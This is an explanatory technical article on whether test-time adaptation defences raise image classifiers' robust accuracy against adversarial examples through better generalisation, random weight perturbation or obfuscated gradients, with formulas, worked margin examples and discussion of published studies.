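# Why test-time adaptation raises accuracy on adversarial examples: better generalisation or random parameter perturbation

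## What test-time adaptation does, and three explanations for its gains

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model's parameters on unlabelled test inputs before predicting their labels. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, to help them handle pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Some have since tried it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. They report higher robust accuracy for several of these defences than for the same trained model without adaptation (the static model). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack.

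Test-time adaptation may raise accuracy on adversarial examples because the update moves the weights towards values that suit the test input better. Any change to the weights may also be enough, because an attack computed for the old weights then fails.

### Attacks, and training against them

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. This lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that a person barely notices.

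Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem and the defender's problem into one formula. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $L$ for its loss, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\epsilon$ for the budget. The adversarial risk is

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

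The expression is the average, over images $x$ with true labels $y$, of the highest loss that a permitted perturbation can cause. An attack tries to solve the maximisation inside the brackets. Adversarial training tries to choose $\theta$ to make the whole expression small. At each training step, it attacks the current images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats one small move:

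$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big).$$

Each step shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping keeps the total change within the budget. A common setting is ten steps with $\alpha=2/255$. The gradient depends on the weights $\theta$, so PGD fits its perturbation to those particular weights.

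PGD can stop short of the true maximum, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that every imperfect attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. To tighten the bound, researchers run AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for a nearby decision boundary, and Square Attack uses the model's output scores without any gradients. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it at the 8/255 budget. RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation during inference, because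 AutoAttack's designers built it for static models, so the leaderboard does not rank models that use test-time adaptation.

### The gap between training images and test images

Adversarially trained networks classify attacked training images far more accurately than attacked test images, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. The same network classified about 87% of unattacked test images correctly, so most of the failure was specific to the attack. Static models have since improved, and Croce and colleagues measured 63.0% accuracy on attacked test images for one published in 2020.

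A shortage of training data may explain part of the gap. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. A single training example is enough to classify ordinary points with at most 1% error. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to a fixed amount, the number of examples must grow roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning algorithm. This bound also covers test-time adaptation, because trained weights and a fixed update rule together still form one function from inputs to labels. Adapting to each test point therefore cannot make up for too few training examples in this problem.

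Real networks leave more room for improvement than the toy problem suggests. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured a CIFAR-10 network's error on attacked test images throughout adversarial training. The error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Error on unattacked test images meanwhile fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. So with the same architecture and data, training had passed through weights whose error on attacked test images was about eight points lower than that of the final weights.

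When people credit adaptation with "better generalisation", they mean that it closes this gap. The results of Rice and colleagues make this plausible, since better weights can be reached from the final ones. They don't show that an update on a single unlabelled image moves the weights in the right direction.

### One adaptation step

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that later methods build on. The network is Y-shaped. Its lower layers form a shared feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers that two branches take as input. One branch, the classification head, outputs the class of the object. The other, the self-supervised head, predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task is self-supervised because its labels come from the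 input itself. Sun and colleagues trained all three parts of the network together on the same images, using the sum of the two heads' losses.

At test time an image $x$ arrives without a label. The procedure makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, rotates them, and computes the loss $\ell_s$ of the self-supervised head, for which the correct angles are available. It then takes a gradient step on the weights $\theta_e$ of the shared feature extractor:

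$$\theta_e'=\theta_e-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_e}\ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e),$$

where $\theta_s$ are the weights of the self-supervised head and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Sun and colleagues took ten such steps with $\eta=0.001$. Finally the image passes through the updated extractor and into the classification head, whose own weights have not changed, and out comes the predicted class.

The update uses no class labels. Learning to predict rotation angles therefore helps the network classify cats and dogs only if the two tasks change the shared weights in similar directions. Sun and colleagues made this condition precise for a simple class of models, and it seems to have held often enough in their experiments. The method lowered error on all 15 types of image corruption they tried on CIFAR-10, and from 8.1% to 7.9% on the original test images. These were natural corruptions such as blur, snow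 and pixelation, not ones chosen by an attacker. A defence against adversarial examples typically runs the same kind of update on an adversarially trained network.

The version above resets the weights to their trained values after each prediction. Sun and colleagues also tested an online version, which takes one gradient step per image and keeps the updated weights for the next. On heavily corrupted images the online version often did much better, because thousands of images with the same kind of noise provide a lot of information about that noise. The choice also matters for studying attacks. If the weights are reset, anyone who has the model can work out which weights a given image will produce. In the online version, the weights also depend on every earlier image and can move further from the trained model as more images arrive.

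Methods also differ in what they require during training. The rotation method requires a network trained with a second head. *TTAPS* (2022) contrasts this with "fully" test-time adaptation, which starts with an existing classifier and minimises some loss on the test input, such as one that is lower for confident predictions.

A related family of defences leaves the weights alone and changes the image. Croce and colleagues call this input purification and distinguish it from model adaptation, which alters parameters or internal activations. Researchers are still developing both kinds of defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *R-TPT* (2025) tunes CLIP's prompt parameters for each test image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) keeps every weight fixed and adds a counter-perturbation that moves the image away from where the attacker left it. Only methods that change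 parameters raise the question of whether random changes to the weights would have worked equally well, though moving the image can also make an attack fail.

### Three explanations for a higher score

According to the generalisation explanation, accuracy rises because the gradient step moves the weights towards ones that classify this particular input better. In the conference slides for their paper, Croce and colleagues describe the hope behind such defences similarly. They say a model that reacts differently to attacked and natural images might gain robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test inputs that it classifies correctly).

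According to the perturbation explanation, the direction of the update hardly matters. Many evaluations use a transfer attack, in which evaluators compute the image perturbation on the static model and then show the attacked image to the adapted one. That perturbation was the worst one for the old weights, but there is no reason for it to be the worst for the new ones. Some attacks may also leave an image only just across the decision boundary. AutoAttack, as Croce and colleagues note, does not further increase the model's confidence in the wrong class once it has produced an error. A small shift in the boundary, even a random one, may then return the image to the correct side.

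A third possible explanation is that the attack accounted for the update but failed for technical reasons. Researchers call a model's gradients obfuscated when an attack that follows them misses adversarial examples that exist. Adaptation can easily cause this, because an attack on the full defence must differentiate through the update. Gradients can vanish or explode over many steps, and some operations, such as projecting a value back into a permitted range, may have no useful gradient. The extra computation makes the attack harder still. Among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined, inference took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the static model, and an attacker faces that delay at every step of the attack. One warning sign of obfuscated gradients is that a crude single-step attack beats a careful multi-step one, which should not happen when the gradients are sound.

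Expectation over transformation (EoT) is one of two techniques that help against obfuscated gradients. It is for defences that make random choices. The attacker runs the defence many times on the same input and averages the gradients, so that the resulting perturbation works against most of the random outcomes instead of only one.

Attackers use the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against defences that contain a step with no usable gradient. They run that step normally to compute the output, but compute the gradient as if the step were a simple function, often one that returns its input unchanged.

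The three explanations can all be true at once. Any directed update also moves the weights, so a defence that improves generalisation will also make attacks computed on the old weights fail, and its gradients may be hard for an attacker to follow. The evidence can show how much each effect contributes to the gain.

One way to find out is to replace the update with matched random perturbation, which is random weight noise scaled in each layer to the size of the adaptation update. The noise has to be matched layer by layer because a method like the one above changes the feature extractor but not the classification head, so adding noise to the head would make the comparison unfair. Suppose that under a transfer attack the static model scores 50%, the randomly perturbed model 53% and the adapted model 54%. Moving the weights that far in a random direction would then account for three of the four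 percentage points gained. The remaining point would depend on the direction of the update, but it would not prove better generalisation, because a directed update might only be better than noise at countering this one attack.

An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence including its test-time update, can test for that. Let $\theta(x+\delta)$ stand for the weights that the model has after adapting to the attacked image. The attacker now looks for

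$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(\theta(x+\delta),\,x+\delta,\,y\big).$$

The weights are no longer a fixed target, since they move whenever the attacker changes the image.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we would expect if a single explanation accounted for the whole gain. The second column covers unattacked images, and the other columns compare robust accuracy with the static model's.

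| Explanation | Clean accuracy after adaptation | Matched random perturbation, under a transfer attack | Adaptation, under a transfer attack | Adaptation, under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Holds steady or rises | Little or no gain | Gain | Much of the gain remains |
| Perturbation | Holds steady if the displacement is small, falls if it is large | Most or all of the gain | Gain | Most or all of the gain disappears |
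| Obfuscated gradients | No prediction | No gain | No gain, because the static model's gradients are sound | The gain disappears once the attack has useful gradients, for instance through BPDA or EoT |

A transfer attack can expose obfuscated gradients, but it cannot separate generalisation from perturbation, because we would expect a gain under either explanation. It is also easy to run incorrectly, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model. If the static model is already robust, most of the "attacked" images given to the adapted model are clean, and the adapted model scores well on them whatever its update does. Croce and colleagues recommend passing on the failed perturbations instead, because an image that nearly fooled the static model may fool the adapted one.

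The adaptive column also needs careful reading, because an attacker who knows the update can choose pixels that spoil it, for example by making the rotation task misleading. An update that really improves the weights for images from a transfer attack could therefore help less, or not at all, under an adaptive attack. If the gain vanishes, as it did for most of the defences that Croce and colleagues tested, the defence offers little security, but adaptation may still have helped on the fixed images from the transfer attack. A gain that remains under a strong adaptive attack is much harder to explain by displacement alone, at least when the update involves no randomness.

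Clean accuracy seems to be the weakest of the four tests, because even if the perturbation explanation were correct, a small enough parameter change would leave it unchanged. Yet one argument for the generalisation explanation relies entirely on the claim that random perturbation would lower clean accuracy and adaptation does not.

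## The argument from accuracy on unattacked images

The argument runs as follows:

1. Random perturbation of a network's weights lowers its clean accuracy.
2. Test-time adaptation does not lower clean accuracy.
3. So the gain in robust accuracy from test-time adaptation does not come from random perturbation.

If the argument worked, researchers could skip the noise experiments and the adaptive attacks, and only measure accuracy on unattacked images with and without adaptation.

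The generalisation explanation is most appealing for networks whose training prepared them for the update, because that training gives a specific reason to expect the update to point in a useful direction.

### Training a network for its own update

Huang (2021) described a method of this kind in a seminar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It fine-tunes an adversarially trained network at test time on a self-supervised task, much as Sun and colleagues did with ordinary networks. Huang developed the method with Liu, Salzmann, Süsstrunk and Zhang. In their later manuscript, *Test-time Adaptation for Better Adversarial Robustness*, they also argue that the Bayes-optimal robust classifier must adapt to its test input.

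Sun and colleagues trained on the sum of the classification and rotation losses, which does not ensure that the two tasks change the shared weights in similar directions. Huang's meta adversarial training addresses this by including the test-time fine-tuning in the training phase.

The general technique behind this is meta-learning, which trains a network so that a later update will work well. Combined with adversarial training, one round goes roughly like this:

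1. Attack a batch of labelled training images.
2. Take the self-supervised step that the network would take at test time on these attacked images, ignoring their class labels. This turns the weights $\theta$ into new weights $\theta'$.
3. Use the class labels to measure how well $\theta'$ classifies the attacked images.
4. Return to $\theta$ and adjust it so that the classification loss in step 3 falls.

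Step 2 is the inner update and step 4 the outer update. Together they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\ell_s(\theta,x+\delta),\;x+\delta,\;y\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $\ell_s$ the self-supervised loss and $\eta$ the size of the inner step. When $\eta$ is small, the expression inside the brackets is approximately

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell_s.$$

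The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second lowers the total when the two gradients point the same way, so training favours weights at which a step on the self-supervised task also moves the prediction towards the right class. Huang says meta adversarial training has the same purpose, which is to strengthen the correlation between the two tasks and so provide a good starting point for fine-tuning.

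*MT3* (2021) applied meta-learning to natural corruptions and adapted to a single test image at a time. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points over the method of Sun and colleagues. This was a relative increase of 9.57%, which implies accuracies of about 76% for *MT3* and 69% for the earlier method. The result suggests that preparing a network for its update can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the preparation, because *MT3* also used a different self-supervised task.

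Huang tested his method on CIFAR-10 and on STL10, a ten-class set with far fewer labelled training images, using several self-supervised tasks. He reported that it consistently improved robust accuracy under both white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the model, and black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only its outputs. "White-box" can mean that the attacker knows only the trained weights or also accounts for the test-time update, and the difference matters a lot here. Croce and colleagues found that none of the adaptive defences they evaluated significantly improved on static ones, and that some weakened the underlying static model.

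Meta-training also complicates the argument from clean accuracy in two ways. First, the outer update trains the network to classify well with $\theta'$, the weights after adaptation. If the inner step is tiny, $\theta$ has to classify well too. If the step is large, or there are many steps, the network may come to depend on the update and classify poorly without it. Adaptation would then raise clean accuracy in a way that random noise would not, but only because the unadapted network was a poor baseline. A fair comparison therefore also needs an ordinary adversarially trained network that never adapts.

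The second complication is the choice of attack in step 1. Suppose the trainer computes the attack for $\theta$ and then rewards $\theta'$ for classifying the attacked images correctly. The network could learn a directed update that moves its weights to where this particular attack no longer works. It could then outperform random noise and keep its clean accuracy, yet still fail against an attacker who anticipates the update. The argument's conclusion would then be true, since the gain would not come from *random* perturbation, but the generalisation explanation would still be false.

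### Two gaps between the premises and the conclusion

Everyone agrees that the adaptation update follows a gradient, but according to the perturbation explanation, a random change of the same size would also have raised robust accuracy by about as much. The argument can rule this out only with a further premise, that any noise large enough to raise robust accuracy is also large enough to lower clean accuracy. Without it, the first premise may be true of large perturbations but irrelevant to the small ones that adaptation makes.

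Designers of randomised networks already tune the size of the noise. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, for example, keeps random weights between an upper and a lower bound to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

The argument also has a gap when the random noise is as large as the update. Suppose that such noise would lower clean accuracy by two points, while adaptation leaves it unchanged. Then the direction of the update matters for clean images, but it may still not matter for attacked ones. The update might happen to run along directions in which the weights can move a long way without affecting predictions on clean images, and the attack might fail simply because the weights are no longer where the attacker expected them to be.

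### A worked example with margins

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a real network. Define an image's margin as the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The model classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive. Now add random noise to the weights, and suppose that this shifts each margin by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. An image that had margin $m$ before the noise ends up with the correct label with probability

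$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi(m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With $\sigma=0.1$, a clean image with a margin of +2 changes label only if its margin shifts by 20 standard deviations, which practically never happens. An attacked image with a margin of −0.05 needs a shift of only half a standard deviation, so the noise restores the correct label about 31% of the time. If the attacked image's margin is −1, it needs a shift of ten standard deviations, and the noise almost never recovers it. The table also shows results for larger $\sigma$.

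| Image | Margin before noise | Correct with $\sigma=0.1$ | Correct with $\sigma=0.5$ | Correct with $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, far from the boundary | +2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 84% |
| Clean, near the boundary | +0.2 | 98% | 66% | 54% |
| Attacked, barely misclassified | −0.05 | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Attacked, clearly misclassified | −1 | under 0.01% | 2% | 31% |

Suppose there are 1,000 test images, all with clean margins of +2. Under attack, the static model still classifies 500 correctly, all with margins of at least +0.5. Of the other 500, 100 have margins of −0.05 and 400 have margins of −1. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ recovers about 31 images and loses practically none, so robust accuracy rises from 50% to about 53% while clean accuracy stays the same. Contrary to the argument, small random noise can therefore produce this kind of gain in robust accuracy.

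The example does depend on where the margins lie. If 100 of the images that survived the attack had margins of +0.05 instead, the noise would flip about 31 of those to the wrong class, and the gain would disappear. Noise helps only when more images sit just below zero than just above it. We can make this precise. Let $p_-$ be the density of margins just below zero and $p_+$ the density just above. If both are roughly constant over a few standard deviations, the change in accuracy is approximately

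$$\Delta\approx\frac{\sigma\,(p_--p_+)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

An attack that stops at the model's first mistake could create such an imbalance.

No attack has pushed clean images to one side of zero, so their density is probably smooth there. The formula above then gives no change, leaving a smaller effect of about $-\sigma^2p'(0)/2$, where $p'(0)$ is the slope of the density at zero. A decent classifier has more clean images just above zero than just below, so the slope is positive and accuracy falls. This loss is proportional to the square of the noise, whereas the gain on attacked images is proportional to the noise itself, so halving the noise halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. If an attack does leave an excess of images just below zero, some level of noise should therefore raise robust accuracy while barely lowering clean accuracy.

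In a real network, noise in the weights may shift some images' margins much more than others, and the average shift need not be zero. But the first premise has to hold for small noise as well as large, and nothing about neural networks in general guarantees that small noise noticeably lowers accuracy on unattacked images.

### Directed updates that lower clean accuracy

The second premise is also false for some methods. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) adapts networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method changes the scale and shift values in the network's normalisation layers and re-estimates the averages they use. One part of the loss pushes the network towards confident predictions, and the other keeps the predictions spread across the classes so that the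 network doesn't give every image the same label.

As a sanity check, the paper tested the method on clean ImageNet validation images, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the network's own predictions are a less reliable guide than the true labels it was trained on.

This drop does not show that the update acts like random noise. With one version of the loss, the same method raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 2.4% to 41.5% on images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, and from 5.4% to 50.7% on images with severely reduced contrast. A random change to the normalisation layers is unlikely to produce such gains. Mummadi and colleagues also adapted the network to only some of the images, or only some of the classes, and then tested it on all of them. Even a small subset was enough for reasonable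 accuracy on the whole set, which suggests that the network had learned to compensate for the corruption rather than just fitting the images it saw.

An update can improve generalisation on one kind of image and damage it on another, so neither a fall in clean accuracy nor steady clean accuracy shows whether a defence works through random displacement.

A directed update can even reduce accuracy on the images it adapts to. TENT, an earlier method that Mummadi and colleagues used for comparison, minimises the entropy of the network's predictions, which makes them more confident. On the low-contrast images, its accuracy was 27.5% after one pass through the data but fell to 1.3% after five, below the unadapted network's 5.4%. TENT has no term that keeps the predictions spread across classes, and Mummadi and colleagues attribute that kind of collapse to the entropy loss.

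Unlike the defences against adversarial examples, most of the networks in these experiments had ordinary training without attacks, and they adapted to thousands of images over several passes. An adversarially trained network that takes a few steps on one image and then resets might lose no accuracy on clean images. The drop of 1.5 to 2.5 points therefore can't be used to predict the effect of Huang's method, but it does mean that anyone using the second premise has to show that it holds for the method in question.

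### Clean accuracy may hold because the weights barely move

TENT reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images less than the loss functions that Mummadi and colleagues proposed did. Their explanation suggests another problem with the argument. Networks are usually very confident on clean images from a familiar distribution, and the gradient of the entropy is close to zero when a prediction is confident, so TENT presumably changes the network very little.

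The difference between the losses is large. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the top class's score peaks at about 0.22, when the network gives that class a probability of about 82%. At 99.9% it has fallen to about 0.007. One of the alternative losses instead uses the logarithm of the top class's probability divided by the combined probability of all the others:

$$L_{\text{hlr}}=-\log\frac{\hat y_{c^*}}{\sum_{i\neq c^*}\hat y_i}.$$

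Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $c^*$ is the most probable class. The gradient with respect to the top score is −1 however confident the network is. Such a loss therefore keeps updating the network on clean images long after the gradient of the entropy loss has nearly vanished. The comparison is imperfect, because Mummadi and colleagues also used a different optimiser and learning rate for TENT, but the mechanism is plausible.

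If it is right, a method can preserve clean accuracy by leaving the weights nearly unchanged on clean images, without finding a good direction for them. The same method may move the weights much further on attacked images, where predictions are often less certain or the self-supervised task is harder. In the margin example, suppose the update amounts to noise with $\sigma=0.02$ on clean images and $\sigma=0.5$ on attacked ones. The clean images at +0.2 would be ten standard deviations from the boundary and would keep their labels. The attacked images at −0.05 would return to the correct class 46% of the time. Clean accuracy would stay steady and accuracy under attack would rise substantially, even though every update was random.

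The usual form of the argument compares adaptation with noise of one fixed size, even though the size of the adaptation update can vary from image to image. A proper test of the perturbation explanation has to match the size of the noise to that of the update for each image and each layer. If a clean image produces a small update, the matched noise would also be small, and might do no more harm than adaptation does.

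Results on natural corruptions also suggest that adaptation often changes little on clean images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods with an unadapted model on CIFAR-10 images altered with 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. All three methods improved average accuracy ($p<10^{-12}$ for each), and their lead over the unadapted model grew with severity. Clean images lie at the mild end of that scale, so one would expect adaptation to make little difference to them.

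### Where the argument has force

A rise in clean accuracy is better evidence than no drop. As the margin calculation shows, random noise can raise clean accuracy only if more clean images lie just below the boundary than just above it, which would be odd for a trained classifier. A very small rise could still be luck, and the improvement Sun and colleagues measured on the original CIFAR-10 test images amounted to only about 20 images.

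Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so adversarially trained networks have more room to improve there. Sun and colleagues saw this drop in their own adversarially trained baseline. If adaptation recovered several points of the lost accuracy, the gain would be very difficult to attribute to random noise.

But a gain on clean images could come from correcting a mismatch in batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. In an adversarially trained network, those averages come at least partly from attacked images, so they may suit clean test images poorly. Adaptation can replace them with averages from the test images themselves. This would really improve how the network handles clean images, and the improvement would depend on the direction of the change. Attacked test images, however, should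 resemble the attacked training images much more closely, so there is less mismatch to correct. A gain on clean images may therefore have little to do with any gain under attack.

The argument is strongest against the idea that adaptation acts like *large* random noise. In the table, noise with $\sigma=2$ recovers 31% of the clearly misclassified images, but it also makes the network misclassify 16% of the clean images that were far from the boundary. If a defence recovers many clearly misclassified images and loses no clean accuracy, random noise of a single size explains it poorly. Noise whose size varies with the image could still explain it, but that noise would have to be much larger on attacked images than on clean ones.

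Evaluators could check which case they are in by recording each attacked image's margin on the static model, then looking at the margins of the images that adaptation recovers. Noise too weak to affect clean accuracy might have recovered these images if most of their margins were close to zero, but could not have done so if many were far below zero.

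## What theory predicts for a directed update and for a random one

The margin calculation treated a change to the weights as noise and used only its size. An adaptation step also has a direction, and theory can predict when that direction lowers the classification loss, even though the step uses no class labels. It can also predict how a random step of equal length changes that loss.

### When a self-supervised step lowers the classification loss

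Sun and colleagues begin with a small linear model. A matrix $A$ turns an input $x$ into features, and two vectors turn those features into predictions: $v^\top Ax$ for the main task and $w^\top Ax$ for the self-supervised one. Both tasks use squared error. Let $e_m$ be the true main value minus the prediction, and $e_s$ the same for the self-supervised task. One gradient step on the self-supervised loss changes $A$, which moves the main prediction by

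$$\eta\,e_s\,(v^\top w)\,\|x\|^2.$$

The main error shrinks if this movement has the same sign as $e_m$ and the step is not too long. The signs match, for example, when both predictions are wrong in the same direction and $v^\top w$ is positive, meaning that the two tasks use the features in similar ways. At one learning rate the main error becomes zero, but finding that rate would require the true label.

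Their theorem extends this to other losses. Suppose that for every image and label the classification loss $L$ is differentiable and convex in the weights, and also $\beta$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. Suppose too that neither the classification gradient nor the self-supervised gradient is ever longer than $G$. If for some $c>0$ an image satisfies

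$$\langle\nabla L,\nabla\ell_s\rangle>c,$$

then one self-supervised step with learning rate $\eta=c/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the classification loss on that image.

The proof starts from an upper bound that smoothness provides:

$$L(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_s)\le L(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L,\nabla\ell_s\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla\ell_s\|^2.$$

The middle term is the decrease in loss from moving in a useful direction, and the last term is the largest increase that curvature can cause. The decrease is proportional to $\eta$ and the largest increase to $\eta^2$, so a small enough step always lowers the loss. With the theorem's learning rate, the loss falls by at least $c^2/(2\beta G^2)$.

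The bound already implies that steps shorter than the best one also help, and it holds for any smooth loss, so Sun and colleagues did not need convexity to show this. The smoothness assumption is therefore a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to deep networks than their non-convex losses. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and the gradient can jump where a unit switches on. Even a smooth network may have a very large $\beta$, which makes the guarantee tiny. With $c=0.01$, $\beta=100$ and $G=10$, for example, the permitted learning rate is one millionth and the guaranteed fall in loss is $5\times10^{-9}$. Sun and colleagues reused the learning rate from the last epoch of training instead of deriving one from these constants.

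One of their preliminary experiments suggests that analysing a single step is reasonable. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 worked almost as well as the usual ten steps at 0.001. If the gradient had changed a lot over the ten steps, the results would probably have differed more.

### Gradient correlation on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues tested whether the condition matters in a deep network, using 75 corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test set made from 15 corruption types at five severities. For each copy, they averaged the inner product of the two gradients over the images and compared this average with the fall in test error from adaptation. The correlation was 0.93 for the method that resets its weights after each image and 0.89 for the online method.

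If displacement alone explained the gains, there would be no obvious reason for correlations this high between the gains and the inner product. Corruption severity could produce part of the pattern, though, because the inner product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. Heavy corruption probably lengthens both gradients, because the network does worse on both tasks, and it also leaves more errors for adaptation to correct. Comparing the cosine of the angle with the gain, separately at each severity, would be a cleaner test. The images also had only natural corruptions, and each point was an average over a whole test set, so we can't infer how often the condition holds for a single attacked image.

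Sun and colleagues' results on video frames include a class, airplanes, for which the self-supervised task breaks down. Compared with the same network without adaptation, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but stayed at 70.2% on airplanes. Most of the airplane frames they inspected had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation. The network can then solve the task without using the airplane itself, so the self-supervised gradient may be close to zero. Other frames show an airplane in an open sky, where even a person cannot tell which way is up. The gradient may be large for these frames, but there is little reason to expect it to point in a direction that helps classification.

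### Updates that follow the network's own predictions

The inequality holds for any label-free loss, including the entropy that TENT minimises. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* lists TENT among three methods that use only the network's predictions and the statistics of the current batch of images. For a single image and two classes, we can work out the sign of the inner product exactly.

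Let $m$ be the margin of the correct class and $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$ its predicted probability. The classification loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-p)$. The derivative of the entropy is $-m\,p(1-p)$. Both losses depend on the weights only through $m$, so

$$\langle\nabla L,\nabla\,\text{entropy}\rangle=m\,p\,(1-p)^2\,\|\nabla_\theta m\|^2.$$

This is positive when the network already classifies the image correctly and negative when it does not, so a small entropy step reinforces the existing prediction, whether right or wrong. If an attack has pushed an image just across the boundary, random noise has some chance of bringing it back, whereas a small entropy step on that image alone moves it further from the boundary on the wrong side. Any recovery after an entropy step must therefore come from another source, such as other images in the batch or re-estimated normalisation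 averages. A rotation task does not have this problem, because its labels do not depend on the predicted class.

### What a random step does to the loss

Now let $u$ be a random step of length $r$ in a network with $d$ parameters, with every direction equally likely. To second order,

$$L(\theta+u)\approx L(\theta)+\nabla L^\top u+\tfrac12u^\top Hu,$$

where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss and so describes its curvature. For every step $u$ the opposite step $-u$ is equally likely, so the first-order term averages to zero. This leaves

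$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+u)]-L(\theta)\approx\frac{r^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, divided by $d$, is the average curvature over all directions. Near a minimum, no direction curves downwards, so random steps raise the loss on average. Training brings the weights near a minimum of the average loss on the training images, but not of the loss on one attacked test image. The average curvature of that loss could be negative, so noise could lower its expected value.

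A two-parameter example shows the difference between directed and random steps. The classification gradient is $(1,0)$, the self-supervised gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$, the curvature matrix is the identity, and the step length is 0.1. Both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6, so the self-supervised step changes the classification loss by $-0.1\times0.6=-0.06$ to first order. Curvature adds $0.1^2/2=0.005$, for a total of $-0.055$. A random step has the same curvature term, but its first-order change averages zero, so its mean change is $+0.005$.

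| Step of length 0.1 | Change in classification loss |
|---|---|
| Directly against the classification gradient | −0.095 |
| Self-supervised, gradient (0.6, 0.8) | −0.055 |
| Random, on average | +0.005 |
| Self-supervised on an unrelated task, gradient (0, 1) | +0.005 |
| Self-supervised on an opposed task, gradient (−0.6, 0.8) | +0.065 |

If the two tasks are unrelated, the directed step does exactly as badly as the average random one, and if they conflict, it does worse. The step can also be too long. With the gradient $(0.6,0.8)$, the best length is 0.6, and any step longer than 1.2 raises the loss.

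In two dimensions, about 48% of random steps lower the loss, and about 30% lower it at least as much as the self-supervised step does. Chance alignment with the gradient is much weaker in a large network. With a million parameters, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed gradient has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the self-supervised gradient had a cosine of just 0.01 with the classification gradient, its first-order effect would still be ten times that of a typical random step of the same length. This is a good theoretical reason to expect direction to matter.

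The same calculation complicates the comparison with matched random perturbation. In a large network, random noise moves an image's margin much less than a gradient step of the same length to which the outputs are sensitive. Matched noise might therefore leave robust accuracy unchanged because it barely affects the outputs, even if a larger random change to the outputs would have defeated the attack. Reversing the adaptation step would be another useful control, because the reversed step has the same length in every layer and, to first order, moves the margin equally far in the opposite direction.

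In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any prediction. Noise of a fixed size would then be small relative to the first layer's weights and large relative to the second's. For this reason, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) scales its random directions to the size of the trained weights, one convolutional filter at a time.

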